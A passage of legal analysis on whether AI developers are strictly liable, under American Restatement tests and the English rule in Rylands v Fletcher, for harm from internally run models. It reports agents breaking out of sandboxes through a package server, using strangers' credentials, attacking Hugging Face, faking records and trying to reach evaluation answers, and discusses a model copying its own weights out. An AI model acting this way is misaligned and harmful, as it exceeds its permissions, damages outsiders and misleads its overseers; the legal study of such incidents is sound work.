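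The harder problem is how broadly to describe the activity. If the activity is "using AI models", it is common and mostly harmless. Anthropic's real-time system, for example, blocked only a tiny share of its agents' actions. If it is running a new model on hacking tasks with its filters off, few organizations do it and the danger is much more obvious. Claimants will therefore prefer the narrow description, but it leaves out the everyday coding and research that make up internal deployment, so anyone harmed by that work would probably have to prove negligence.

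Developers may prefer an even narrower description. Anthropic could argue that its break-ins came from one mistake in setting up a network, which was carelessness in a particular act, and cite *Burkett* for the point that the danger must be inherent in the activity. The claimant would answer that setup mistakes are a known risk of hacking tests, just as a misjudged charge is a known risk of blasting. The claimant has the better argument if such mistakes keep happening despite reasonable care, which is a question for the test of abnormal danger.

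Strict liability can also depend on where the activity takes place. The California judges accepted that blasting in a developed area calls for strict liability, while blasting on a remote mountainside may not. This distinction did not help Lockheed, even though its site was largely undeveloped, because its land bordered the ranch on three sides. A court could similarly distinguish a hacking test on a computer with no outside connection from one on a computer that can reach the internet through a package server.

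## Whether internal use meets the American test for an abnormally dangerous activity

A developer that runs its own model is carrying on the activity, but it is strictly liable only if a court classifies the activity as abnormally dangerous. Under section 520 of the Second Restatement, which the American Law Institute published in 1977, a court weighs six factors:

- how likely the activity is to harm people, land or belongings
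- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity falls outside common usage
- whether the activity is out of place where the defendant carries it on
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A claimant doesn't need all six, but one alone is rarely enough.

In 2010, the Third Restatement replaced the list with two requirements in section 20(b), both of which a claimant must satisfy. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors. Common usage matters more than before because, as Ramakrishnan points out, an activity in common usage cannot qualify.

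Most states that recognize abnormally dangerous activities still use the six factors. They include California, New Jersey and Washington, whose law governed the Hanford case. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, though a court may apply the law of the state where the damage happened. Few states have adopted the Third Restatement's test, and Texas courts have generally declined to recognize abnormally dangerous activities as a category.

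The leading case on the six factors concerns a chemical spill. In January 1979 a railroad tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic liquid, at a yard near Chicago. American Cyanamid had made the chemical, leased the car and loaded it with 20,000 gallons, of which about 4,000 escaped. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. The state ordered Indiana Harbor Belt, the railroad that ran the yard, to clean up the spill, and the railroad sued Cyanamid for the $981,022.75 it had spent.

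In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), the federal trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable. Posner reversed that ruling for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). The two courts read the Second Restatement's factors very differently, although *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) explains that both assumed Illinois would follow the Restatement and both treated whether an activity is abnormally dangerous as a question for the judge.

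One of Posner's reasons was that he doubted a company that merely ships a chemical should be liable for the route the railroad takes. That reason would not help an AI developer that runs its own model, because the developer is more like the railroad than the shipper.

### Three uses compared

The table applies the factors to an unreleased model that writes the developer's code, an agent in a long training run with network tools, and a test of hacking ability with the safeguards off. The last row gives the likely result under the Third Restatement.

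| Factor | Writing the developer's code | Long training run with network tools | Hacking test, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Fails | Arguable | Met |
| Great harm likely | Probably fails | Arguable | Arguable |
| Risk remains despite reasonable care | Met, but the remaining risk is small | Probably met if the task needs the live internet | Disputed |
| Outside common usage | Probably fails | Probably met | Met for now |
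| Out of place | Fails | Disputed | Met if the test can reach the internet |
| Danger outweighs value | Fails | Disputed | Probably fails |
| Third Restatement | Fails | Uncertain | Depends on care and on physical harm |

The degree of risk is already lower for coding than for the other two uses. Anthropic's real-time system blocks very few of its agents' actions, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a case in which everyday coding harmed an outsider. In training and other research at OpenAI, by contrast, agents used strangers' credentials in May 2026 while looking for a missing file. Hacking tests led to almost all the known break-ins.

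Even for hacking tests, a developer could argue that break-ins are very rare, since Anthropic's first review of more than 140,000 runs found them at only three companies. Cyanamid similarly argued that railroads moved large quantities of acrylonitrile every year without incident. The trial judge was not persuaded, because a spill could do great harm even if spills were rare. Developers also run so many tests that a low rate per run still produces several incidents a year.

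The likely size of the harm is harder to judge. A spill of acrylonitrile can poison a neighborhood, while the known break-ins have mainly led to investigation and cleanup. A claimant would have to point to what the agents could have done with the access they gained, such as the administrator rights they held at Hugging Face. The Third Restatement also requires physical harm, which is a serious obstacle for most of the 2026 victims.

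### AI coding and unreleased models

In one sense every internal use is uncommon, because only the developer runs an unreleased model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, argues more broadly that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology, because they take enormous computing resources.

Few companies build these models because computing is expensive, but companies of all kinds now use AI models to write code. If a carmaker drives a prototype on a public road, a court would treat the trip as driving even though no other company uses that car. The answer might change if the prototype carried an experimental fuel that could explode. Similarly, a developer that uses a new model for ordinary programming is doing something common, unless the internal version has fewer safeguards or wider permissions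 than customers' copies.

The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* measured how common an activity is by how many people take part in it, which helps claimants. Cyanamid said that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost daily, but the judge replied that very few people ship 20,000 gallons of it by tank car. By this measure, hacking tests with the safeguards off are uncommon even if a handful of developers run them by the hundred thousand. The Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment without ruling on this point, so the judge's reading has little authority, but it fits the law on blasting. Courts treat blasting as uncommon because few people do it, even though construction projects use explosives all the time.

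Posner explained the common-usage factor differently. He thought that if an activity is extremely common, like driving, people either do not regard it as very hazardous or have worked out how to do it safely. Neither is true yet of tests in which hundreds of agents look for ways to break into systems.

Ramakrishnan objects that dangerous abilities will spread to many developers, including some outside the United States, until it becomes hard to call developing such models abnormally dangerous. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model. Clark expected open-source models from China to do so within a year and a half.

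Ramakrishnan mostly discusses the release of models, and his objection is weaker against hacking tests. If ten more companies build models that can hack, only ten more will need to test them. The number could grow much faster if ordinary security firms start running open models without filters against their clients' systems. That could defeat the claim under the Third Restatement, but it would only weaken one factor under the Second.

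The evidence on common usage is mixed for the training runs. OpenAI let agents use the web in some research runs, while Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it avoided real-world-facing tasks in training. A court would struggle to call such training common if a leading developer avoids it.

### Whether care could remove the risk

Posner thought a court should first ask whether care can prevent the accident. If it can, negligence, the normal rule, works. Strict liability is useful when care isn't enough, because a company that has to pay however careful it was has a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. Negligence often gives it no such reason.

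In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner found that the railroad could rely on negligence, because somebody had been careless with the tank car and the danger of a spill from a well-maintained car was negligible. He contrasted the spill with *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a Washington case in which a gasoline tanker exploded. The explosion could have destroyed the evidence of what went wrong, which was a reason for strict liability. He also noted that the acrylonitrile had not escaped by corroding the tank. If it had, the spill might have happened despite everyone's care.

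Posner's point about corrosion also applies to AI. A setup mistake had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they did not break out of anything. Someone could have caught the mistake by trying to open an outside website before the test began. The failure resembles a badly maintained tank car, and Posner's reasoning therefore points to negligence rather than strict liability.

In July, OpenAI's agents themselves breached their containment through an unknown flaw they found in the package server. An ordinary inspection would not have revealed the flaw, and the danger came from the ability OpenAI was testing, so this looks much more like a case for strict liability.

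But OpenAI's case also involves a good deal of carelessness, because the company resumed testing after the June takeover of the same server. A careful developer might have concluded that the agents would find another flaw, even if it couldn't have known which one. The more warnings a developer has had, the more easily a claimant can prove negligence and the weaker the argument that care would have been useless.

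A developer could also have removed the route to the internet. The tasks in OpenAI's test involved attacking a program that the agent already had, so OpenAI could perhaps have copied the necessary software packages into the sandbox in advance. Some tasks might have failed because a component was missing, and staff would have lost time. If those losses were modest, reasonable care required disconnection, and a developer that stayed connected was negligent. If they were prohibitive, the risk remained despite reasonable care, which helps a strict liability claim. The factor concerns the risk that remains after reasonable care, even if further precautions could have removed it. The first Restatement, from 1938, was harder on claimants because it required a risk that even the utmost care could not eliminate.

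A developer would therefore struggle to defeat both a strict liability claim and a negligence claim with the same evidence, so a claimant should bring both. The railroad in *Indiana Harbor* did, and the trial judge wondered in his opinion why it sought judgment only on strict liability.

A developer can't disconnect a model used for ordinary coding, so it has to rely on monitoring, which can miss things. Some risk therefore remains whatever the developer does, which literally meets the care factor. But the remaining risk is small, as it is for driving, and a court wouldn't call the work abnormally dangerous on that basis.

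Training with network tools falls between coding and hacking tests. An agent can't learn to use the live web without access to it, though a developer could often substitute a saved copy. Strict liability could work here as Posner intended, because a developer that had to pay for every accident would think harder about which runs needed the live web.

The Third Restatement's test is also difficult for claimants because it assumes that everyone, including outsiders, takes reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that its agents would have failed if Hugging Face users had not exposed their credentials and Modal's customer had not left a program open. This argument is stronger against Modal's customer than against Hugging Face, where the agents also used previously unknown flaws.

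The risk must also be foreseeable. A claimant should only have to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if, as OpenAI could say, nobody expected 700 agents to organize an attack through a message board. A break-in is the obvious danger of an agent that has instructions to hack. As Sykes notes, strict liability generally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. So if the servers running a hacking test overheated and started a fire, the neighbors would have to prove negligence.

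The evidence is usually better than it was in *Siegler*. OpenAI's agents left written reasoning, so nobody has to guess what happened, as an investigator might after an explosion. But agents faked some of the records, and the developer owns all of them.

### What place means for networked software

The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* considered place the most important factor. He thought an activity was in the wrong place if an accident there would do much more harm than the same accident somewhere else. The rail yard was next to a residential area, and the leak had contaminated its water supply.

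Posner considered whether moving the activity would help. American railroads run through hubs in big cities, so a shipper can't easily avoid those cities. A detour might be longer or use worse track, which could make an accident more likely. He even suggested that the houses were in the wrong place, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

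A model's physical location hardly matters when it does its damage through a network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done the same from a data center in a desert. The systems the computer can reach matter more, and a court willing to update the factor would treat them as the place. The trial judge's reading then works quite well, because an internet connection lets a hacking agent that could otherwise damage only its own machine reach millions of strangers.

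Posner's reading is even more favorable to claimants in hacking tests. Cyanamid couldn't reroute the country's railroads, but a developer can move a test to a disconnected machine by changing settings and copying files. However, a careful developer would already have made such an easy change, so winning on the location factor makes the claim look more like negligence.

Coding is different because a developer's own systems are the natural place for its own work. Training agents on a saved copy of the web instead of the live web would reduce the danger but might defeat the purpose of the training.

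A developer might use the O'Hare comparison against Hugging Face, arguing that it chose to operate on the internet, where attacks are constant, and that it hosted the kind of test material the agents wanted. But a company whose business is hosting files for the public can't leave the internet, and protecting itself against ordinary criminals does not mean that it accepted an attack arising from an AI company's test. Sykes observes that Posner never settled whether the people exposed to a danger should be the ones to move.

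Sykes would have preferred to dismiss the strict liability claim on the ground that the railroad had assumed the risk, because it handled dangerous cargo as part of its business and a chain of contracts connected it to Cyanamid. If an agent wrecked a test environment that a company like Irregular was running for a developer, that reasoning could defeat the company's claim, but it would not affect a claim by an outsider who had no part in the test.

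The place factor still concerns physical location when a model controls machinery. An unreleased model running a chemistry laboratory beside a school would raise the same question about location as the rail yard did.

### The case for strict liability

Weil bases his argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* on a limit of negligence law, which considers how carefully someone acted but not whether the activity was worth its risk to others. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts in AI cases to examine the developer's precautions and ignore the decision to build a system that nobody fully understands. Since AI safety is an unsolved problem, a developer could follow every best practice and still impose a serious risk on other people.

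In a paper that he quotes in an online exchange, Weil calls the risk that remains despite reasonable care the key question and expects controversy over it. He says that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that strict liability is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine", though he believes that courts should adopt it if they accept the evidence of catastrophic risk. When a critic wrote that Weil accepted that frontier AI was extremely unlikely to fit the definition, Weil objected that he had not conceded this.

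His concession covers training and deploying advanced AI in general. A hacking test with the safeguards off is a narrower activity that has led to actual break-ins, and it resembles the rocket tests that some courts have treated as ultrahazardous. A judge could find such a test abnormally dangerous without ruling on software in general. That ruling would still be new, because the established examples involve explosives, poisons and other physical dangers.

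Henson compares AI with nuclear energy because the makers of both admitted they didn't fully understand how much harm their creations could do. She would keep the Second Restatement's test for AI but drop the common usage and place factors. Dropping common usage would help people harmed by everyday internal deployment more than victims of hacking tests, because such tests are already uncommon. People harmed by everyday deployment would still have to show a high degree of risk, and the record so far doesn't support that.

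Henson would also copy the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a larger accident and caps their liability. Weil rejects the cap. He argues that it makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but he wants developers to treat the risk of a catastrophe as a threat to their own finances.

Eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Duke law professor Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that models are becoming better at hacking, that guardrails will always be imperfect, and that the remaining danger to digital infrastructure should therefore carry strict liability. He would make the company hosting a model and the company using it jointly liable, and he thinks this would spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

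Porcaro calls the OpenAI attack a perfect example, but he describes a test with few safeguards, which is better evidence of carelessness than of a risk that care can't remove. In his other, more useful example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model it was testing tried to breach the Institute's evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible task. This suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, though an attempt that a sandbox stops is also evidence that containment can work.

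Porcaro admits that his case "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm rather than financial loss or stolen data. He suggests that state legislatures could act instead.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its activity causes, even though some of the benefits may go to other people. He thinks this would discourage valuable activities, and he considers it likely that liability costs drove some vaccines off the market. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused medical information would have its model refuse to answer far more often than is good for patients.

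Much of this argument does not apply when the developer keeps the model to itself. The model has no customers, and the developer gets most of the benefit of faster coding and research through later sales, so it can weigh that benefit against the damage it would have to pay for. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judgment of 1880, *Powell v. Fall*, which held that if a dangerous machine can't earn enough to cover the harm it does, its owner should stop using it. He answers that real markets don't work so neatly, but the principle fits a company's private use of a model better than it fits a product that helps millions of strangers.

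Of developers' internal uses, hacking tests come closest to being abnormally dangerous, but they also benefit outsiders the most, because developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Strict liability could push a developer to test less. Ramakrishnan makes the related point that liability already discourages companies from investigating their own products, and that strict liability would make damaging discoveries even more expensive. A developer could avoid most of the liability cost by testing on disconnected machines, which strict liability should encourage. But if nothing else required the tests, some developers might find it cheaper to skip them.

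The economist Steven Shavell and Weil both propose combining strict liability with subsidies to address the problem of outside benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a government could never target subsidies accurately, because a general-purpose model has too many uses. That is a good reply for released models but a much weaker one for internal use, where a government could pay for safety tests.

He also objects that nobody can draw a clear line around dangerous abilities. If a model that can carry out a long attack on a power company without help is abnormally dangerous, he asks, what about one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code? The only difference is how much harm each is likely to cause, and he thinks a negligence court can weigh that more openly.

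Courts could decide a case about internal use by asking what the developer did with the model, without classifying the model's abilities. For example, they could ask whether the developer told the model to attack something, switched off the filters and left it with internet access. Company records would usually show this. Dangerous conduct is harder to identify in training, where OpenAI's agents misused credentials without any instruction to hack. A rule limited to hacking tests would miss that, while a rule covering any agent with network tools would also cover a lot of harmless work.

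*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, warns that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they can call an activity they favor ordinary and apply negligence instead. This could easily happen in AI cases because frontier AI has powerful supporters. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for negligence, products liability, strict liability or legislation, depending on the use and the harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes strict liability for all AI harms. Neither position rules out strict liability for one narrow kind of internal use.

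Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. He argues that a court can find a company negligent simply for doing something that can't be done without unreasonable risk. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said people shouldn't play cricket where it creates a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks courts don't question people's decisions to drive because society accepts the risks of driving, but that society has not accepted the risks of releasing a dangerous AI system.

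He is probably right about major decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the June takeover. Weil's point is stronger for routine experiments. A jury can ask whether a company should have released a drug, but it would struggle to say which of a developer's many thousands of test runs were worth doing, especially when only the company knows what it learned from them. Negligence liability may therefore do little to reduce the number of risky runs if the developer conducts each one with care.

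His last major objection concerns harm too large for any company to pay for. He imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can choose between a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage and a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the less harmful option. Under negligence, taking extra care might save the company by persuading a jury that it wasn't at fault. The objection applies equally to internal and released models, but it has little bearing on the break-ins of 2026, since the developers could easily pay for that damage.

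Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe of that size. He proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk. By his calculation, if 1,000 such accidents came before every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times larger than the maximum a company could insure. If only ten did, punitive damages would probably be too weak.

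## Whether the harm must escape from the developer's control, as in Rylands v Fletcher

Under the American tests, it doesn't matter whether the injured person was inside or outside the defendant's premises, but in England this can decide the case. English law has no general strict liability for dangerous activities. Its nearest equivalent, the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, covers only harm from something that escapes from a place the defendant occupies or controls. That condition fits a flood, but it is hard to apply to a model that stays on its developer's computers and causes damage through a network.

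### From a reservoir to a tyre fire

Rylands owned a cotton mill in Lancashire that needed more water. Lord Wilton allowed him to build a reservoir on Wilton's land, and Rylands hired engineers and contractors to do it. The contractors found old mine shafts in the ground and didn't seal them properly. Nobody involved knew that the shafts led towards a nearby coal mine that Fletcher was working. As the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine, causing £937 of damage.

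In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held Rylands liable even though he hadn't been careless himself. It approved a rule that Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below: a person who brings onto his land and keeps there, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land must be "non-natural". Reservoirs frightened people at the time because a dam near Sheffield had burst in 1864 and killed about 250.

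In *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), the House of Lords declined to extend *Rylands* into a general principle that dangerous businesses pay for the harm they cause. Mrs Read, a munitions inspector, was injured in August 1942 when a shell exploded in a factory run by J. Lyons & Co, killing one man and injuring others. She didn't allege negligence, but argued that anyone making explosive shells should be strictly liable to people on the premises as well as outside. The trial judge agreed and awarded her about £575, but the Court of Appeal reversed the award. The House of Lords dismissed her appeal because nothing had left the factory. Viscount Simon said that an escape happens only when the thing passes beyond the land that the defendant occupies or controls.

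The next major restriction came in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery had repeatedly spilled small amounts of a solvent, which seeped underground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The tannery won because nobody there could have foreseen this damage at the time of the spills. Lord Goff's judgment, which Legal Guide's *Dangerous Escapes* reprints in part, made foreseeable damage a condition of liability, but a defendant can still be liable when the escape itself was unforeseeable.

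In *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a water pipe serving a block of 66 flats leaked undetected for a long time. The water washed away an embankment that supported a gas main, and the gas company spent £93,681 on repairs. The House of Lords rejected the company's claim under *Rylands* because a pipe supplying flats was neither exceptionally dangerous nor an unusual use of land. Two of the judges also said that the rule does not cover death or personal injury, since it protects only rights in land.

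The Court of Appeal's *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012) concerned an electrical fire that ignited about 3,000 tyres at a Hereford tyre shop and destroyed the business next door. The trial judge found no negligence but held the shop strictly liable. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Court of Appeal judgment on Rylands v Fletcher strict liability* (2012), a summary by the winning side's barristers, all three appeal judges disagreed that the shop was strictly liable. Two held that the dangerous thing itself must escape, and the tyres had not.

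After these cases, a claimant in England has to prove that:

- the defendant brought a thing onto land, for the defendant's own purposes, and kept it there
- the defendant knew, or should have known, that it would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped
- the use of the land was extraordinary
- the thing escaped
- the escape damaged the claimant's interest in land, in a way the defendant could have foreseen

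Few claimants win under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Transco* that the lawyers could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which anyone had won under it, though he thought the rule too well established to abolish. Lord Hobhouse defended it more warmly, arguing that the person who creates a risk, and is the only one able to control it, should bear the loss. That reasoning fits internal use well, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

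### Whose land, and whether software is a thing

A developer that rents a data center could not defeat the claim on the ground that someone else owns the building, because Rylands didn't own the land under his reservoir either. It might have a stronger defense if it occupied no land and only sent work to a cloud company's machines.

In *Smith v Scott* (1973) the judge said that the person liable is whoever owns or controls the dangerous thing, who is normally the occupier of the land. A developer controls its model wherever the model runs. But in *Transco* Lord Bingham described the rule as applying between two occupiers of land, and on that view a developer that rents a cloud company's computers by the hour may fall outside it. The cloud company occupies the land but didn't bring in the model for its own purposes, so a strict reading could leave nobody liable.

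The land requirement is a bigger obstacle for claimants. If Hugging Face were an English company that kept its files on rented machines in another firm's building, it would probably have no interest in the land where the break-in happened. Stolen credentials are also not damage to land. A court would have to loosen the rule considerably before it reached the question of escape.

Software is easier to fit into the rule than it looks, because the thing that escapes need not be solid. Blackburn's own examples included stenches. In *National Telephone Co v Baker* (1893), current from an electric tramway leaked through the ground and disturbed a telephone company's lines. The judge held that the rule covered electric current, although the tramway won because it was acting under statutory powers.

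Commands sent over a network resemble electric current leaking into a telegraph cable, in that one party generates a signal and another receives it. The comparison isn't exact, because current disturbs a cable directly, whereas a command does harm only if the receiving computer carries it out. A developer might cite *Eastern and South African Telegraph Co v Cape Town Tramways* (1902), where leaking current had garbled the signals in a telegraph cable. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British colonies, rejected the claim because the cable was unusually sensitive, reasoning that people can't increase their neighbors' liabilities by putting their own property to a special use. This argument would have little force against a company with an ordinary web server, because connecting a server to the internet is no longer a special use of property.

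### An exceptional danger and an unusual use

Lord Bingham's test of danger helps claimants in one respect, because it depends on how much harm the thing could do if it escaped, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". A developer would therefore gain little from showing that almost all of its test runs passed without incident. The same evidence would help it in America, where the degree of risk is a separate factor.

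The claimant must still show an exceptional danger, and that depends on what the developer was doing with the model. The trial judge in *Stannard* found that tyres don't ignite unless something else is already burning fiercely, and the appeal judges refused to call them exceptionally dangerous. Similarly, a model that writes code for its developer would usually harm an outsider only through an unusual sequence of events. A model running hacking tasks with its filters off is closer to the tannery's chemicals. The developer would also struggle to deny that it recognized the danger, because it runs those tasks to measure it.

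The unusual-use condition resembles the American requirement that an activity be uncommon, but English judges apply it more strictly against industry. In *Cambridge Water*, the tannery argued that tanneries commonly used the solvent. Lord Goff replied that being common in one industry was not enough, and called the storage of large amounts of chemicals on industrial premises "an almost classic case of non-natural use". The same reply would apply to developers who argued that every frontier company runs hacking tests.

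Developers also could not rely much on the public benefit of testing. The judges in *Transco* distrusted an older formula that exempted uses of land "proper for the general benefit of the community". Lord Walker thought that courts can't sensibly weigh the general good against the risk to an individual. An American court applying the Second Restatement, however, would weigh the two.

A developer's best argument on this point may be insurance. Lord Hoffmann suggested asking whether the claimant could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage. Companies can buy insurance against cyberattacks, so a break-in might look like an ordinary business risk under this test. Lord Hobhouse rejected the idea in the same case, pointing out that insurance costs money and that nobody excuses careless drivers because some people have comprehensive cover. His argument is the stronger one for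 AI tests, because the claimant would be paying premiums for a danger that the developer introduced.

Statutory authority removes many dangerous works from the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. If Parliament authorizes a reservoir, neighbors harmed by it normally have to prove negligence. No British statute specifically authorizes AI developers to run dangerous tests, so a private developer couldn't use this defense.

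### A thing or a person

English judges have disagreed about whether the "thing" that escapes can be a person. In *Attorney General v Corke* (1933) a landowner let people live in caravans on his field, and some of them fouled the surrounding land. The judge held the landowner liable under the rule. In *Smith v Scott* a council housed a disruptive family next door to an elderly couple, who sued the council. The judge refused to apply the rule because a landlord gives up control of the property to its tenants. He thought the caravan case could have been decided on other grounds.

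An AI agent has something in common with both. Like the tenants, it makes choices that nobody dictated, and it can persuade other agents to join in. Dunlop wrote in *Liability for Damage Caused by Things* that lawyers trained in the common law tend to be baffled by the idea of a thing acting on its own, because they attribute liability to human activity.

But the reason the council wasn't liable in *Smith v Scott* doesn't apply to a developer that runs its own model, because the developer hasn't handed the model over to anyone.

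The rule in Rylands has always covered some things that act by themselves. Blackburn's first example was straying cattle, which can walk into a neighbor's corn on their own. Comparing an AI model to cattle fits the law better than comparing it to a tenant.

A developer might also argue that its agents were beyond its control, like the vandal in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), who blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. The Privy Council held that an occupier is not liable for a stranger's malicious act. But an agent is not a stranger, since the developer started it and gave it its task. Accepting loss of control over one's own model as a defense would defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to hold people liable when they fail to control what they have collected.

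Contractors do not count as strangers for the defence that a stranger caused the escape. The defendant in *Rylands* was liable even though only his contractors had been careless. Anthropic would find it just as hard to avoid liability by blaming its contractor Irregular for leaving an internet connection open.

### What leaves when the weights stay put

The developer collects the weights and keeps them on its computers. Nothing in the published accounts of the July attack suggests that OpenAI's agents copied any weights out. The agents sent commands through the package server, and those commands did the damage at Hugging Face.

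*Stannard* hurts claimants most on the escape requirement. *Nuisance* (New Law Journal, 2012) summarizes the decision as requiring the escape of the thing the defendant brought onto the land, not of a fire that this thing started or fed. A developer would compare its model's weights to the tyres in that case and the model's commands to the fire. On that comparison, a break-in carried out over a network could not satisfy the rule unless the model itself got out.

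A claimant could answer that the dangerous "thing" is instead the running agent, which reaches outside through its commands, as the tramway's current reached the telephone lines in *Baker*. The judges in *Stannard* accepted that a fire can itself be the dangerous thing if the occupier lit it deliberately or negligently. Nobody lit the fire in that case, but OpenAI started its agents on purpose and set them hacking tasks. A court would have to accept that an agent can be in two places at once, or at least that it can act where none of its hardware is. That would extend the rule, but by less than it may seem, because the tramway in *Baker* also kept its generators on its own premises.

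The argument would be easier to make on the facts of some incidents. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published started inside Anthropic's boundary and did its damage outside it, much as the water did in Rylands. Anthropic hadn't brought the package onto its premises, because Claude wrote it there, but the tramway also generated its own current rather than bringing it in.

The weights would most clearly escape if a thief took them, but the stranger defense from *Rickards* would then protect a developer that had guarded them properly. If a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, the developer could not blame a stranger, and the claimant would satisfy even the strictest reading of *Stannard*. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of rogue deployment, but none of the known cases has involved it.

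Leaving a sandbox is not an escape in the legal sense. The legal-research company Alexi quotes a judgment in which the claimants argued that a dangerous thing escapes when it leaves the spot on the defendants' land where it should be kept. The court held that it must leave the defendants' control. When OpenAI's agents took over its package server in June, they were out of the sandbox but still on OpenAI's network. The legal escape came only when they reached somebody else's computer. Before then, anyone harmed inside the company would, like Mrs Read, have had no claim under Rylands v Fletcher.

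### When the developer opened the connection

The word "escape" suggests an accident, and some judges have refused to apply the rule to a deliberate release. In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), police fired a canister of CS gas into a gun shop to drive out an armed man, and the shop burned down. The judge was inclined to think that the rule didn't cover intentional releases. The owner won in negligence, because the police had no firefighting equipment on hand.

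In *Smith v Inco* (2011), homeowners sued over nickel particles that had settled on their homes over decades of emissions from a nearby refinery. They won at trial but lost in the Ontario Court of Appeal. The court reasoned that running the refinery was not an unusual use of the land, and it treated the *Rylands* rule as covering mishaps rather than the expected results of normal operation.

These cases divide the 2026 incidents in an odd way. Anthropic thought that its hacking tests had no internet access, so Claude's break-ins were mishaps. OpenAI's agents got online in July through a flaw that the company didn't know about, much as the water in Rylands escaped through unknown mine workings. In May, however, OpenAI had allowed some research agents to use the web, and they used strangers' exposed credentials. A developer could argue that nothing escaped in such a case, because it had given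 the agents web access itself.

Read literally, this gives a developer that tried to contain its model a stricter duty than one that didn't try. A court could avoid that result by looking at what the developer meant to release. OpenAI meant its agents to read web pages, but it didn't mean them to log in with other people's credentials, so the logins were accidental even if the connection was deliberate. The police in *Rigby*, by contrast, meant to put gas into the shop.

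That reading would cover many accidents during everyday internal deployment, where models often need live connections. It wouldn't help a claimant if the developer knew that its agents misused the connection every week and carried on, because the harm would then resemble the refinery's dust. That claimant would be better off suing in negligence, or in private nuisance, which protects people's use of their land against continuing interference.

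### David Hart on the OpenAI breach

In *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026), the barrister David Hart applied *Rylands* to the attack on Hugging Face, assuming that both companies were English. He wrote that an escaped agent that can conspire with other agents is "certainly something" likely to do mischief in Blackburn's sense. He also recognised that a claimant might need strict liability because nobody can easily look inside a model to prove what went wrong.

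But he didn't think the existing rule would work. He described it as sidelined into a branch of private nuisance that deals with isolated escapes from land. The courts would have to create a modified claim, which he thought unlikely. Most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and trespass to goods, which covers direct interference with someone's belongings, might fill the gaps.

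Hart's prediction is probably right, but negligence and trespass leave a bigger gap than his conclusion implies. He accepted that OpenAI might not have been negligent if it couldn't reasonably have spotted the flaw in its software, and he compared the company to Rylands, who didn't know about the mine workings. He also noted that there is no case on someone who gets into a victim's database unintentionally. If courts sided with the developer on both points, the first victim of a new kind of escape would get nothing, even though Blackburn's rule was made for such a victim.

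The gap may be small on the facts of the OpenAI breach. Agents had already got online through the same server in May, so Hart's argument wrongly treats the July escape as the first, after which others would become easier to foresee. The May warning would give a claimant a good negligence case without any new rule. The gap would matter more for a developer whose containment failed with no earlier warning.

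Lord Walker raised the separate difficulty of proof in *Transco*. He thought it too simple to say that strict liability is unnecessary whenever negligence would lead to the same result, because the claimant may face "a powerful corporate opponent". Under the rule in *Rylands*, the defendant has to prove an excuse. An AI developer holds nearly all the records of its own tests, so shifting that burden would considerably help even a claimant who could eventually have proved carelessness.

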